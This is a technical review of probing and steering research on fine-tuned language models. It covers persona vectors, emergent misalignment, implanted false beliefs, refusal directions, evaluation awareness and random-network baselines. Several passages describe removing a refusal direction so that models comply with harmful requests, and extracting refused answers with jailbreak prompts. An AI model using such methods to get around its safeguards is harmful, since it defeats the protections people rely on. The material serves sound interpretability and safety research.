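A persona vector is a difference-of-means direction for a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same method for 53 traits. Researchers measure how far fine-tuning shifts the model's activations along each trait's vector, which is called the projection shift.

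According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that the shift along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested persona vectors on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, ranging from slightly wrong to nonsensical. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. Shifts along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also grew as the training answers got worse. However, the models were writing their own answers to neutral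 questions when these shifts were measured, so part of the shift may come from what they wrote.

Chen and colleagues also proposed predicting harmful changes before training by running the training data through the original model and projecting the activations onto the persona vectors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this with two versions of the same false facts. One version instructed the model to assert the false fact, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The two versions had similar projections on all eight persona vectors, but the instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. The projections could be used to detect that the data were false, but not to predict how much misalignment training on them would cause.

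In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of self-generated text by measuring activations at the last token of 115 neutral prompts, before the model had written anything. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in each of four models, and kept the directions fixed while fine-tuning the models on various datasets.

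Most of the movement was along a single axis, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, which explained 78.6% of the variation between runs. Such a shift isn't enough to show that training made a model dangerous, because in Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. The distance moved didn't reliably predict misalignment either. Two Llama models had moved equally far along the axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

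The pattern across all seven traits was much more informative. Nghiem and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the misalignment rate from the seven shifts, and tested it on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning runs on three new datasets. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Training the regression required examples of fine-tuning runs whose misalignment rates were already known. Without them, the sizes of the shifts and the names of the traits would not have been enough to predict the rate.

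The fine-tuning method may also affect how activations shift along a probe direction. Nadaf describes a result by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. With low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the activations moved towards a misaligned persona. The shift aligned less with the persona direction as the matrices' rank increased, and pointed away from it when all the weights were trained. Nghiem and colleagues saw less difference between the two methods, whose shifts had cosines of at least 0.91 with each other in dangerous runs. The studies used different models and directions, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

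### Tracking an implanted belief

Researchers sometimes want to give a model a false belief, for example to study how it would behave if the belief were true. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate thousands of documents that treat the belief as fact and train the model on them. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) used frozen truth probes to check whether this training also damages the model's other beliefs.

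The researchers fitted logistic probes on the original chat model, using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts. When they trained on three of these topics and tested on the fourth, the average AUC was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. They then applied the probes from the original model to fine-tuned models, using statements such as "E exists in the real world" and "E is fictional", where E was a real person or thing, a famous fictional one, or an invented name.

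They implanted the belief in two ways. They either trained the chat model directly on the documents or trained the earlier base model on them and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, which they call grafting. In the original Qwen model, the probe's average probability that an entity was real was 30.0 percentage points higher for real entities than for made-up ones that never appeared in the documents. The gap fell to 18.6 points after grafting and 9.7 points after direct training.

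The models' answers also became worse at distinguishing real from made-up entities, but in a different way from the probe's scores. Nutter and colleagues asked the models about each entity and measured the probability that the next words would be "real" or "fictional". With direct training, the average probability of "real" rose from about 6% to 60% for made-up entities and stayed at about 91% for real ones. The probe's scores changed mostly for real entities, where the average fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up entities rose only from 45% to 50%.

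A general downward shift in the probe's scores would explain the disagreement, because it would lower the scores of real entities and hide part of the rise for made-up ones. The probe also became less accurate on ordinary true and false statements in a chat with no system prompt, where its AUC was 0.978 in the original Qwen model, 0.949 after grafting and 0.899 after direct training. The gap between real and made-up entities may therefore have shrunk partly because of a general change along the truth direction rather than a change in beliefs about those entities.

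In Llama, the conclusion depends on the measure. Direct training reduced the gap in average probability between real and made-up entities from 28.6 to 11.1 points, which suggests that much of the distinction had disappeared. But the AUC for real entities against all unreal ones, including famous fictional characters, fell only from 0.843 to 0.819, so the model apparently still ranked entities almost as well as before.

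Comparing matched statements is safer because a shift common to all statements cancels out. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took the difference between the average probe scores for statements of a true fact and statements of the false one that had replaced it, then divided it by the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. All the models trained to assert false facts did so, but those whose probe scores still favoured the truth were more misaligned. The probe therefore detected a difference that did not show in the models' answers about the facts. The correlation across facts was 0.96 excluding one outlier about Pluto, but its exact value is uncertain because there were only about a dozen facts.

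### When every text moves the same way

Narrow fine-tuning can move activations in a similar direction on every text, even text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. They averaged the activation difference at each position and converted each average into the words it most strongly suggested. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary". Adding a multiple of the average difference to the model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt was unrelated.

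An AI agent that had this information and could send five prompts to each model identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the information, an agent with 50 prompts identified it for only 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. On ordinary web text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama models, but not for Gemma, where replacing activations along other directions had similar effects. Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly reduced the offset. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, so the problem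 is probably worst for the narrow fine-tuning that researchers often use.

The direction of the shift may not be specific to the training data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned for a different trait. On neutral prompts, all 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, including pairs for opposite traits, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. A component common to all 24 models made up about half the length of each shift. If this component happened to point partly along a "dishonesty" probe direction, all 24 models would appear to have become more dishonest. Comparing the trained model with one fine-tuned on similar but harmless data helps rule this out.

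A projection shift doesn't show that a feature responds differently to inputs, since it could be a constant offset that moves toxic and harmless texts equally. Lee et al. and Yang et al. leave this possibility open because they measured neuron activity only on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Measuring the projection on harmless prompts too would help settle the question. If it fell by the same amount on both kinds of prompt, DPO would have shifted activations along the probe direction regardless of toxicity.

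A constant shift can still change behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning which adds a constant vector along a persona direction is equivalent to steering the model with that vector. Lee and colleagues' explanation of DPO also relies on an offset. Suppose a toxic neuron activates when a score exceeds 2, and toxic prompts score 3 while harmless ones score 0. A constant shift of −1.5 lowers the toxic prompts to 1.5, so the neuron stays inactive and the model no longer swears. The two kinds of prompt are still 3 apart, so a probe could separate them as easily as before. Training would have changed the output without reducing the model's ability to recognise toxicity.

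### Changes without a label

A toxicity probe can detect a change in toxicity, but it can't show that the model has also become sarcastic. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from activations without labels, to compare four models before and after narrow harmful fine-tuning. Only 7–27% of the learned features changed at all, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. Among the features that changed most, those for sarcasm, role-play, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions had strengthened, while those for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant had weakened.

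Someone with a probe for harmful medical advice would have missed most of this. Adding more probes helps only with changes the researcher already suspects, but the researcher can measure how much of the average shift the existing probes leave unexplained. If the shift has length 10 and its projection onto the toxicity direction has length 2, that direction accounts for $2^2/10^2$, or 4%, of the shift's squared length. The other 96% could be harmless drift or include a change more important than the one the researcher was looking for.

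## Do a base model's probe directions still work after fine-tuning?

A base model has only been pretrained. Developers fine-tune it into chat and reasoning models, and may produce several of these within months. Fitting a new probe for each one takes time and labelled data, so it would help if the base model's probe direction still worked. Researchers have tried using base directions both to read a property from a fine-tuned model's activations and to steer the model by changing those activations. A direction can work for one of these uses and fail for the other.

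### Truth and refused opinions

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's chat version (Instruct), and a version that other researchers had trained only with supervised fine-tuning on Tulu 3, a public set of example conversations (the SFT model). For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", at layer 12 and the statement's last token. The three directions had high cosine similarity with one another.

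They then left out one topic at a time and used the base direction as a frozen probe on that topic. For statements about cities, the frozen probe classified 95.9% of Instruct's activations correctly, compared with 94.7% for Instruct's own probe. Across six topics, the frozen probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below that of Instruct's own probe to 3.8 points above it. The range was 0.4 points below to 2.2 above on the SFT model, and 0.2 below to 4.7 above on the chat version of Mistral-7B. The frozen probe was more accurate in 12 of these 18 comparisons, so there is no sign that fine-tuning made it less accurate.

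The base direction also steered the fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues asked each model whether a statement was true and added or subtracted the direction to flip the answer. Their measure of success for false statements was

$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

where $P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before the change, and $\tilde P$ is the same difference afterwards. If $P$ is −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.64, the effect is $1.44/1.8 = 0.8$, and a complete flip would score 1. In Instruct, the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 depending on the topic, always within 0.04 of Instruct's own direction. All the models first saw four worked examples with "TRUE" or "FALSE" as the answer, so the base model was doing the same task as its successors. This is harder to arrange for refusal.

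Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tried frozen probes on opinions that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in a particular occupation. There is no reliable truth about such numbers, and the researchers only wanted to predict the model's answers. A base model doesn't refuse, so they asked it directly. They also ran it on the sentence "This document describes [occupation]" and fitted a linear regression from the last token's activation to the model's answer. They then applied the regression to the chat version's activations for the same sentence and compared its predictions with answers they extracted with jailbreak prompts.

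For many attributes of countries and occupations, the frozen probe predicted the chat version's answers about as well as a probe fitted on the chat version. It often did much worse for political figures and invented names, but the probe fitted on the chat version was often poor there too. The study covers only three pairs of fairly small models, and Shrivastava and Holtzman report results from the best layer for each attribute, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. The successes are more informative than the failures, because a frozen probe can succeed only if both the direction and the model's opinion largely survived fine-tuning, while a failure doesn't show which of them changed.

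### Refusal

The refusal experiments build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covers 13 open chat models. In each, removing one direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Du and colleagues looked for such a direction in base models as well. They computed the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the candidate that steered best. They tested it on 100 new requests of each kind and counted the responses that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". These are the results for Llama:

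| Model steered | Direction from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | no steering | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | no steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

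Removing the base direction had almost no effect on Instruct, which still refused 95% of harmful requests. Removing Instruct's own direction reduced refusals to 1%. The base direction also had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both fine-tuned models.

The base model's refusal direction partly worked on the SFT model. Adding it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Removing it had no effect, but removing the SFT model's own direction only reduced refusals to 79%, so removal was a weak test for this model. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is unusually prone to refusing, and that preference training may have reduced this tendency in Instruct. That is possible, but different teams trained the two models separately from the same base model, using different data, so the difference could have many causes.

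The SFT direction worked well on Instruct, where it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. The two fine-tuned models therefore share much of a refusal direction that the method did not find in their common base model. The base model may still have had this direction, since Du and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which refusal directions taken from chat models also steered base models. If so, the base model's later layers could already turn such a direction into a refusal, but harmful requests did not move its activations far along it. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests probably reflected their content more than refusal.

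Du and colleagues conclude that base refusal directions transfer poorly to chat models in general. Their Gemma-2-9B results support this. Removing the base direction left 87% of harmful requests refused, compared with none after removing the chat version's own direction. The Qwen-1.5-0.5B results support it much less. Removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% achieved by removing the chat version's own direction. Adding the base direction was less effective, causing 27% of harmless requests to be refused, compared with 68% for the chat version's own direction.

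### Old features in new contexts

If the base model already had what it needed to refuse, fine-tuning may have changed when existing features become active. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* by training sparse autoencoders on six base models and using them to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. The autoencoders had 65,536 learned directions for each layer studied.

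The base directions still described the chat models well. The share of variance they missed rose by about 5% when the base model was run on chat conversations instead of web text, and by only another 2–3% when the chat version was run on the same conversations. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text. The increase was very small at both steps for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. This may also help explain why Du and colleagues' base refusal direction worked better in Qwen, although they used an older version of the model.

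Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13–17% of web text. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. If each model has 100 active features and 50 are the same, the ratio is 50/150, or 0.33. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so at least half of the features active on these tokens were active in only one model. Some of this difference is expected, because the test included only tokens for which the models' activations already differed.

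Their refusal experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, is more direct. They picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat version, and did the same in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. They then combined each set to approximate the chat version's refusal direction as closely as possible:

| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
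|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Both sets came from the dictionary learned on the base model, so that dictionary contained directions that could control refusal, but the base model didn't activate them strongly on harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues use the term "feature drift" for this change, in which the direction persists but different text activates it.

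The comparison somewhat favours the chat features, because Galichin and colleagues chose them using the same kind of activations that define the refusal direction. The prompts also differed, since one model was given a chat template and the other a plain line break. Even so, the difference in steering is large. Because features can drift, a frozen probe's higher score on harmful requests could come from an old feature that now responds to them, and the feature's old name may no longer describe what activates it.

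### Harmful requests

Tsatsos tested only whether a base model's probe can still be used to read a feature after fine-tuning. For each of four base models, Tsatsos fitted a logistic probe to detect harmful requests and applied it unchanged to two models derived from that base: a reasoning model fine-tuned on text written by DeepSeek-R1 (distillation) and the developer's own chat version.

The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones with similar alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt it had not been fitted on. The angles in the table are between the two models' differences of means, after scaling. The share kept is the frozen probe's separation divided by the separation of a probe fitted on the successor.

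| Base model (AUC) | Distilled: angle | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: share kept | Chat: angle | Chat: change in AUC | Chat: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | 34.9° | −0.003 | 98% | 33.6° | −0.006 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | 35.1° | −0.011 | 88% | 24.2° | +0.017 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | 31.2° | +0.003 | 92% | 17.4° | +0.027 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | 30.5° | +0.010 | 95% | 17.1° | +0.006 | 99% |

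The directions rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the frozen probe's AUC fell by at most 0.011. The uncertainty is larger than these changes, and for one model the reported interval includes a loss of 0.045. But the results were similar on 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, where the changes in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The starting AUCs were lower on OR-Bench (0.67 to 0.84), and the probes had a smaller advantage over a text-only classifier.

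The size of the rotation is a poor predictor of the change in accuracy. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the direction rotated by just 17 degrees and the frozen probe improved by 0.027, but the probe captured only 88% of the available separation. Fine-tuning had made harmful requests easier to detect in that model, and a new probe, which reached an AUC of 0.951, picked up more of that improvement than the frozen one.

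If each class were spread equally in all directions, a probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 82–86% for the distilled models. The frozen probes kept 88–98%. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so did not affect its scores. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because it consists of four averages with a p-value of 0.035, and the chat versions showed no consistent difference from the prediction. The prediction was also not exact for these probes, because $\theta$ is the angle between differences of means and the probes were logistic. Tsatsos also tested the base model's difference of means as a classifier, and it lost at most 0.030 of AUC at any layer.

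Most of the rotation was probably unrelated to harmfulness. Of Tsatsos's 38 control directions, 35 came from arbitrary groupings of the prompts. Under distillation, the harmfulness direction rotated slightly more than any of these 35 in three model families and slightly less than any of them in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family. Distilling one of these models may therefore ordinarily rotate a direction by 30 degrees.

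Reinforcement learning changed the models much less in a preliminary run. The harmfulness directions in the checkpoints Tsatsos tried had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the base model's, and AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main comparison because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

A probe that keeps its AUC can still be a poor detector of harmful requests. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. Choosing a threshold on XSTest did not help. Even in the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic requests. Much of the problem was therefore present before fine-tuning.

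### Why the two harmful-versus-harmless directions behave differently

Du and colleagues and Tsatsos both subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Both included Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. Yet Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the two models' directions, while Tsatsos found an angle of 24 degrees. Their methods differed in several ways:

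| | Refusal directions (Du and colleagues) | Harmful-request directions (Tsatsos) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Harmful instructions against ordinary ones | Safe and unsafe prompts with similar alarming words |
| Format | Chat template for the fine-tuned models, a simple "User" and "Assistant" layout for the base model | Raw text for every model |
| Token position | Fourth from the end in the base model, second from the end in SFT, last in Instruct | Average of the last eight tokens in every model |
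| Layer | Where the direction steered best, chosen for each model (11 in all three) | Where the direction read best, with the same layer for a model and its successors |
| Scaling | None described | Base model's standard deviations |
| Test | Change the activations and count refusals | Read the activations and measure AUC |

Scaling is unlikely to be the reason. Unscaled cosines were higher than scaled ones in Tsatsos's data, so leaving out the scaling should have made Du and colleagues' directions look more alike. Layer selection doesn't explain much either, because all three of Du and colleagues' Llama directions came from layer 11, and Tsatsos found some rotation at every layer.

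Token position is a more likely explanation. In the base model's short layout, the fourth token from the end is at or next to the end of the request, while in Instruct the last token comes just before the model's answer. The low cosine therefore compares different positions as well as different models. Du and colleagues used the same position in every model in the truth experiment. But position can't be the whole explanation, because their Gemma directions both came from the last token of layer 23, and the base direction still failed to steer.

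The best evidence on position comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions and maths problems, to produce 138 versions. Fine-tuning weakened refusal in 84 of these, and one version complied with 92% of harmful requests. They then applied the original chat models' harmfulness probes, unchanged, at two positions.

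At the last token of the request, the probes kept 97–113% of their original separation in every version, however rarely it refused. At the last token of the chat template, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, and the others kept 87%. A probe for request length also lost separation at that token, so some loss there is normal, but its loss followed refusal much less closely. These results fit an earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, that chat models represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

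The reference model in this experiment is a chat model, so the result does not directly show what happens between a base model and its chat version. It does show that fine-tuning can change refusal at one position while leaving harmfulness readable at another. Measuring only AUC would have shown almost no change at either position, since the frozen probe's AUC never fell below 0.981, even at the template's last token.

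After fine-tuning, a base model's probe direction could still detect harmful requests but fail to steer the model toward refusing them. For example, suppose that harmful and harmless requests differ by $(1, 0)$ in the base model, where the first number represents how harmful the request is. In the chat version, they differ by $(1, 3)$ at the point where the answer begins, and the second number makes the model refuse.

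- The two differences are 72 degrees apart, but a frozen probe with weights $(1, 0)$ still finds a gap of 1. If the noise hasn't changed, neither has its AUC.
- Removing the base direction from a harmful request's activation turns $(1, 3)$ into $(0, 3)$, and the model still refuses. Removing the chat version's own direction leaves $(0, 0)$, and it complies.
- Adding $(1, 0)$ to a harmless request leaves the second number at zero, so nothing happens. Adding $(1, 3)$ causes a refusal.

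While the model is still processing the request, the difference might be only $(1, 0.5)$, which is 27 degrees from the base direction and within Tsatsos's range. Both sets of results could then be correct. This explanation is a conjecture, and the example does not account for the SFT model, which refused most harmless requests after Du and colleagues added the base direction. Perhaps in that model, looking harmful enough is sufficient to cause refusal.

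The relation between harmfulness and refusal may also vary between model families. According to *HARC* (2026), the two directions at the prompt are cleanly separate in Llama and Gemma but more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. That would fit Du and colleagues' results, since removing the base direction failed in Llama and Gemma and mostly worked in Qwen. However, the Qwen result is weak evidence because it comes from one very small model.

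For truth, Du and colleagues used the same base direction both to read a chat model and to steer it, but none of these studies did so for harmful and harmless requests. A researcher could take directions from the base model at the end of the request and at the end of the template, with the same prompts and format for both models, and use each to read and steer the chat version. If the explanation above is right, both directions should still detect harmful requests, but neither should control refusal nearly as well as the chat version's own direction.

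### The same direction with a different effect

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* follows one direction through the fine-tuning of Olmo 3 7B and 32B, whose developers released checkpoints of the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final reasoning model, Think. The direction is a difference of means over 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair suggests a real user and the other suggests a test. The researchers computed it separately at each stage, at the last token.

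The directions from the three fine-tuned stages were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one (angles of about 44 and 34 degrees), so nearly all the rotation happened during supervised fine-tuning. The direction already distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations in the base models, did so better after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after that.

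The steering results followed a different pattern. The researchers pushed each model's activations towards the "test" side and had another model rate, from 0 to 3, how strongly the responses showed awareness of being tested. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest effect grew at each stage, even though the direction barely changed after supervised fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect was strongest in the base model, fell after supervised fine-tuning and rose again in Think. The paper's summary mentions only growth at every stage, which does not match its results for the larger model.

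Some of these differences may come from steering strength, because the researchers scaled it to the average length of each model's activations. They also steered each stage with its own direction and did not try the base direction on later stages. This matters little for the three fine-tuned stages, whose directions were nearly the same. Even a cosine of 0.998 did not guarantee that the same kind of steering would have the same effect, so anyone steering a successor with an old direction would need to test the steering itself.

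## Does an accurate probe show that training produced the feature?

A chat model and its base model have both been pretrained, so comparing them cannot show whether pretraining produced a feature. To test that, researchers use an untrained network as the reference, and probes on the trained and untrained networks are sometimes almost equally accurate. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted linear probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, to ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. The probe on ELMo's second layer labelled 96.6% of words correctly, while a probe on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors labelled 96.3% correctly. The first probe's accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the layers above the word vectors had learned anything about parts of speech.

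### Why random networks can be easy to read

A random network scrambles its input without necessarily losing the information in it. Suppose a text has two yes-or-no properties, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them holds. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ gives this label. But if the network happens to contain a neuron that computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, a linear probe can use

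$$a + b - 2\max(0,\ a+b-1)$$

which equals the label in all four cases. A wide random layer contains thousands of arbitrary nonlinear combinations like this one. With enough of them, some weighted sum comes close to almost any reasonably smooth function of the input.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a formal version of this argument, which comes from earlier work on random features. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be the output of a neuron with random weights $\omega$, and suppose that the property $z(x)$ equals a weighted average over all possible random neurons:

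$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big]$$

A layer with $d$ random neurons is a sample from these possibilities. A probe that gives neuron $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$ computes the sample average, and its expected squared error shrinks as the layer gets wider:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat z(x) - z(x))^2\big] \le \frac{K^2R^2}{d}$$

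Here $K$ is the largest output any neuron can have, and $R^2$ is a bound on the average of $\beta^2$, which is larger for more irregular properties. If $K = 1$ and $R = 5$, a layer of 2,500 random neurons is enough to reduce the expected squared error to 0.01.

The result guarantees that good weights exist, but a researcher might not be able to find them from a few hundred labelled texts. For a property as complicated as the truth of a statement, $R$ might also be so large that no practical network would be wide enough. So researchers have to test how well a probe works on a random network of ordinary size.

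### Organised around a factor, or merely readable

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of representation that a linear probe can read equally well. In what they call a linear world model, the factors of interest, such as the positions of objects in a picture, account for most of the variation in the activations. In a kernel machine, most of the variation is unrelated to these factors.

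For example, suppose an activation has 100 numbers with equal variance. Two are the coordinates of an object, and the other 98 are uncorrelated with the coordinates. A probe can recover the coordinates perfectly. But someone who knows only the coordinates can predict just 2% of the variance in the activation. This reverse prediction is the first of three diagnostics that Kutluozen and colleagues propose:

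$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation and $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting weights and constants. If there are $r$ independent factors, their linear effects can fill at most $r$ dimensions, so $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ cannot exceed the share of variance in the top $r$ principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues report the result as a fraction of this ceiling too.

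The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, rescales those top $r$ components to equal variance and measures how much of their variance a linear function of the factors explains. The third, transfer, consists of fitting a probe under one condition and testing it under another.

They tried these diagnostics on a simulation where they knew the factors exactly. A fixed random function turned each point in a square into 256 numbers, and a small nonlinear network turned these into 1,024 features. Some networks kept their random weights, and others learned to output the point's two coordinates. For the transfer test, they fitted the probe on points near the centre and tested it on points further out.

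| Network | Forward $R^2$ (ordinary probe) | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Transfer $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

An ordinary probe does not distinguish these networks. Reverse prediction separates them clearly, but the random network scores fairly well on the other two tests at this width. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably matters because it makes the network less likely to store the coordinates along directions with little variance. However, these networks were trained directly on the coordinates, whereas a general-purpose model is under no such pressure to organise itself around the factors a researcher later chooses.

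### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers on cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, each drawn in an underwater or a Western style. The factors were the 12 coordinates of the people and animals. For DINOv3-B/16, an image model from Meta, forward $R^2$ was 0.91, compared with 0.66 for a random copy. Reverse $R^2$ was 0.19 (31% of the ceiling) for the pretrained model and 0.02 (4%) for the random copy. When a probe fitted on one drawing style was applied to the other, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 for the pretrained model and 0.10 for the random copy.

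The forward scores therefore greatly understate how much pretraining had changed the representation, though the representation was still far from a linear world model. Larger DINOv3 models had higher forward scores but lower reverse scores, so better decoding did not mean that the positions took up more of the representation.

A control with no network makes these results harder to interpret. On the same scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a linear probe on the raw pixels predicted the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.995, better than a probe on any of the pretrained models. The reverse $R^2$ for pixels was 0.17, which is close to DINOv3's and 42% of the ceiling for pixels. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of single objects against plain backgrounds, pretrained and random DINOv3 both had a forward $R^2$ of 0.96, but the reverse $R^2$ was 0.67 for the random network and 0.11 for the pretrained one.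 Colour and position account for much of the variation in such simple images, so a network can score well just by keeping its representation close to the input.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a high score on their diagnostics as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen factors. A low score rules out such a model but leaves other kinds of structure possible, such as a factor that lies along a curve or along a direction with little variance. Toxicity could easily lie along a low-variance direction in a language model, which also represents everything else a text might be about. Its reverse $R^2$ could then be tiny even if training had produced the feature. Reverse $R^2$ can also depend on the scale used to encode the factors. In two of six comparisons on standard image datasets, encoding the same factors differently changed whether the pretrained or the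 random network had the higher reverse $R^2$.

A network can also learn a task without developing new features. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le et al., 2025) describes "lazy" training, in which test accuracy rises while the weights barely change, and "rich" training, in which the network's internal features change to suit the task. A probe could be accurate after either kind of training. The paper's alternative measure is based on how few randomly chosen dimensions are enough to keep the classes linearly separable, and it rose more during training in networks that were learning more richly.

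### Building a fair untrained baseline

The probe's regularisation can make an untrained network score too low. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same fixed penalty for the pretrained and random versions of DINOv3, and the random network's forward $R^2$ was 0.33. When they chose the penalty separately for each network by cross-validation, the random network's $R^2$ doubled to 0.66, while the pretrained network's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The random activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the fixed penalty constrained their probe much more. Relying on the fixed penalty would have greatly overstated the effect of pretraining.

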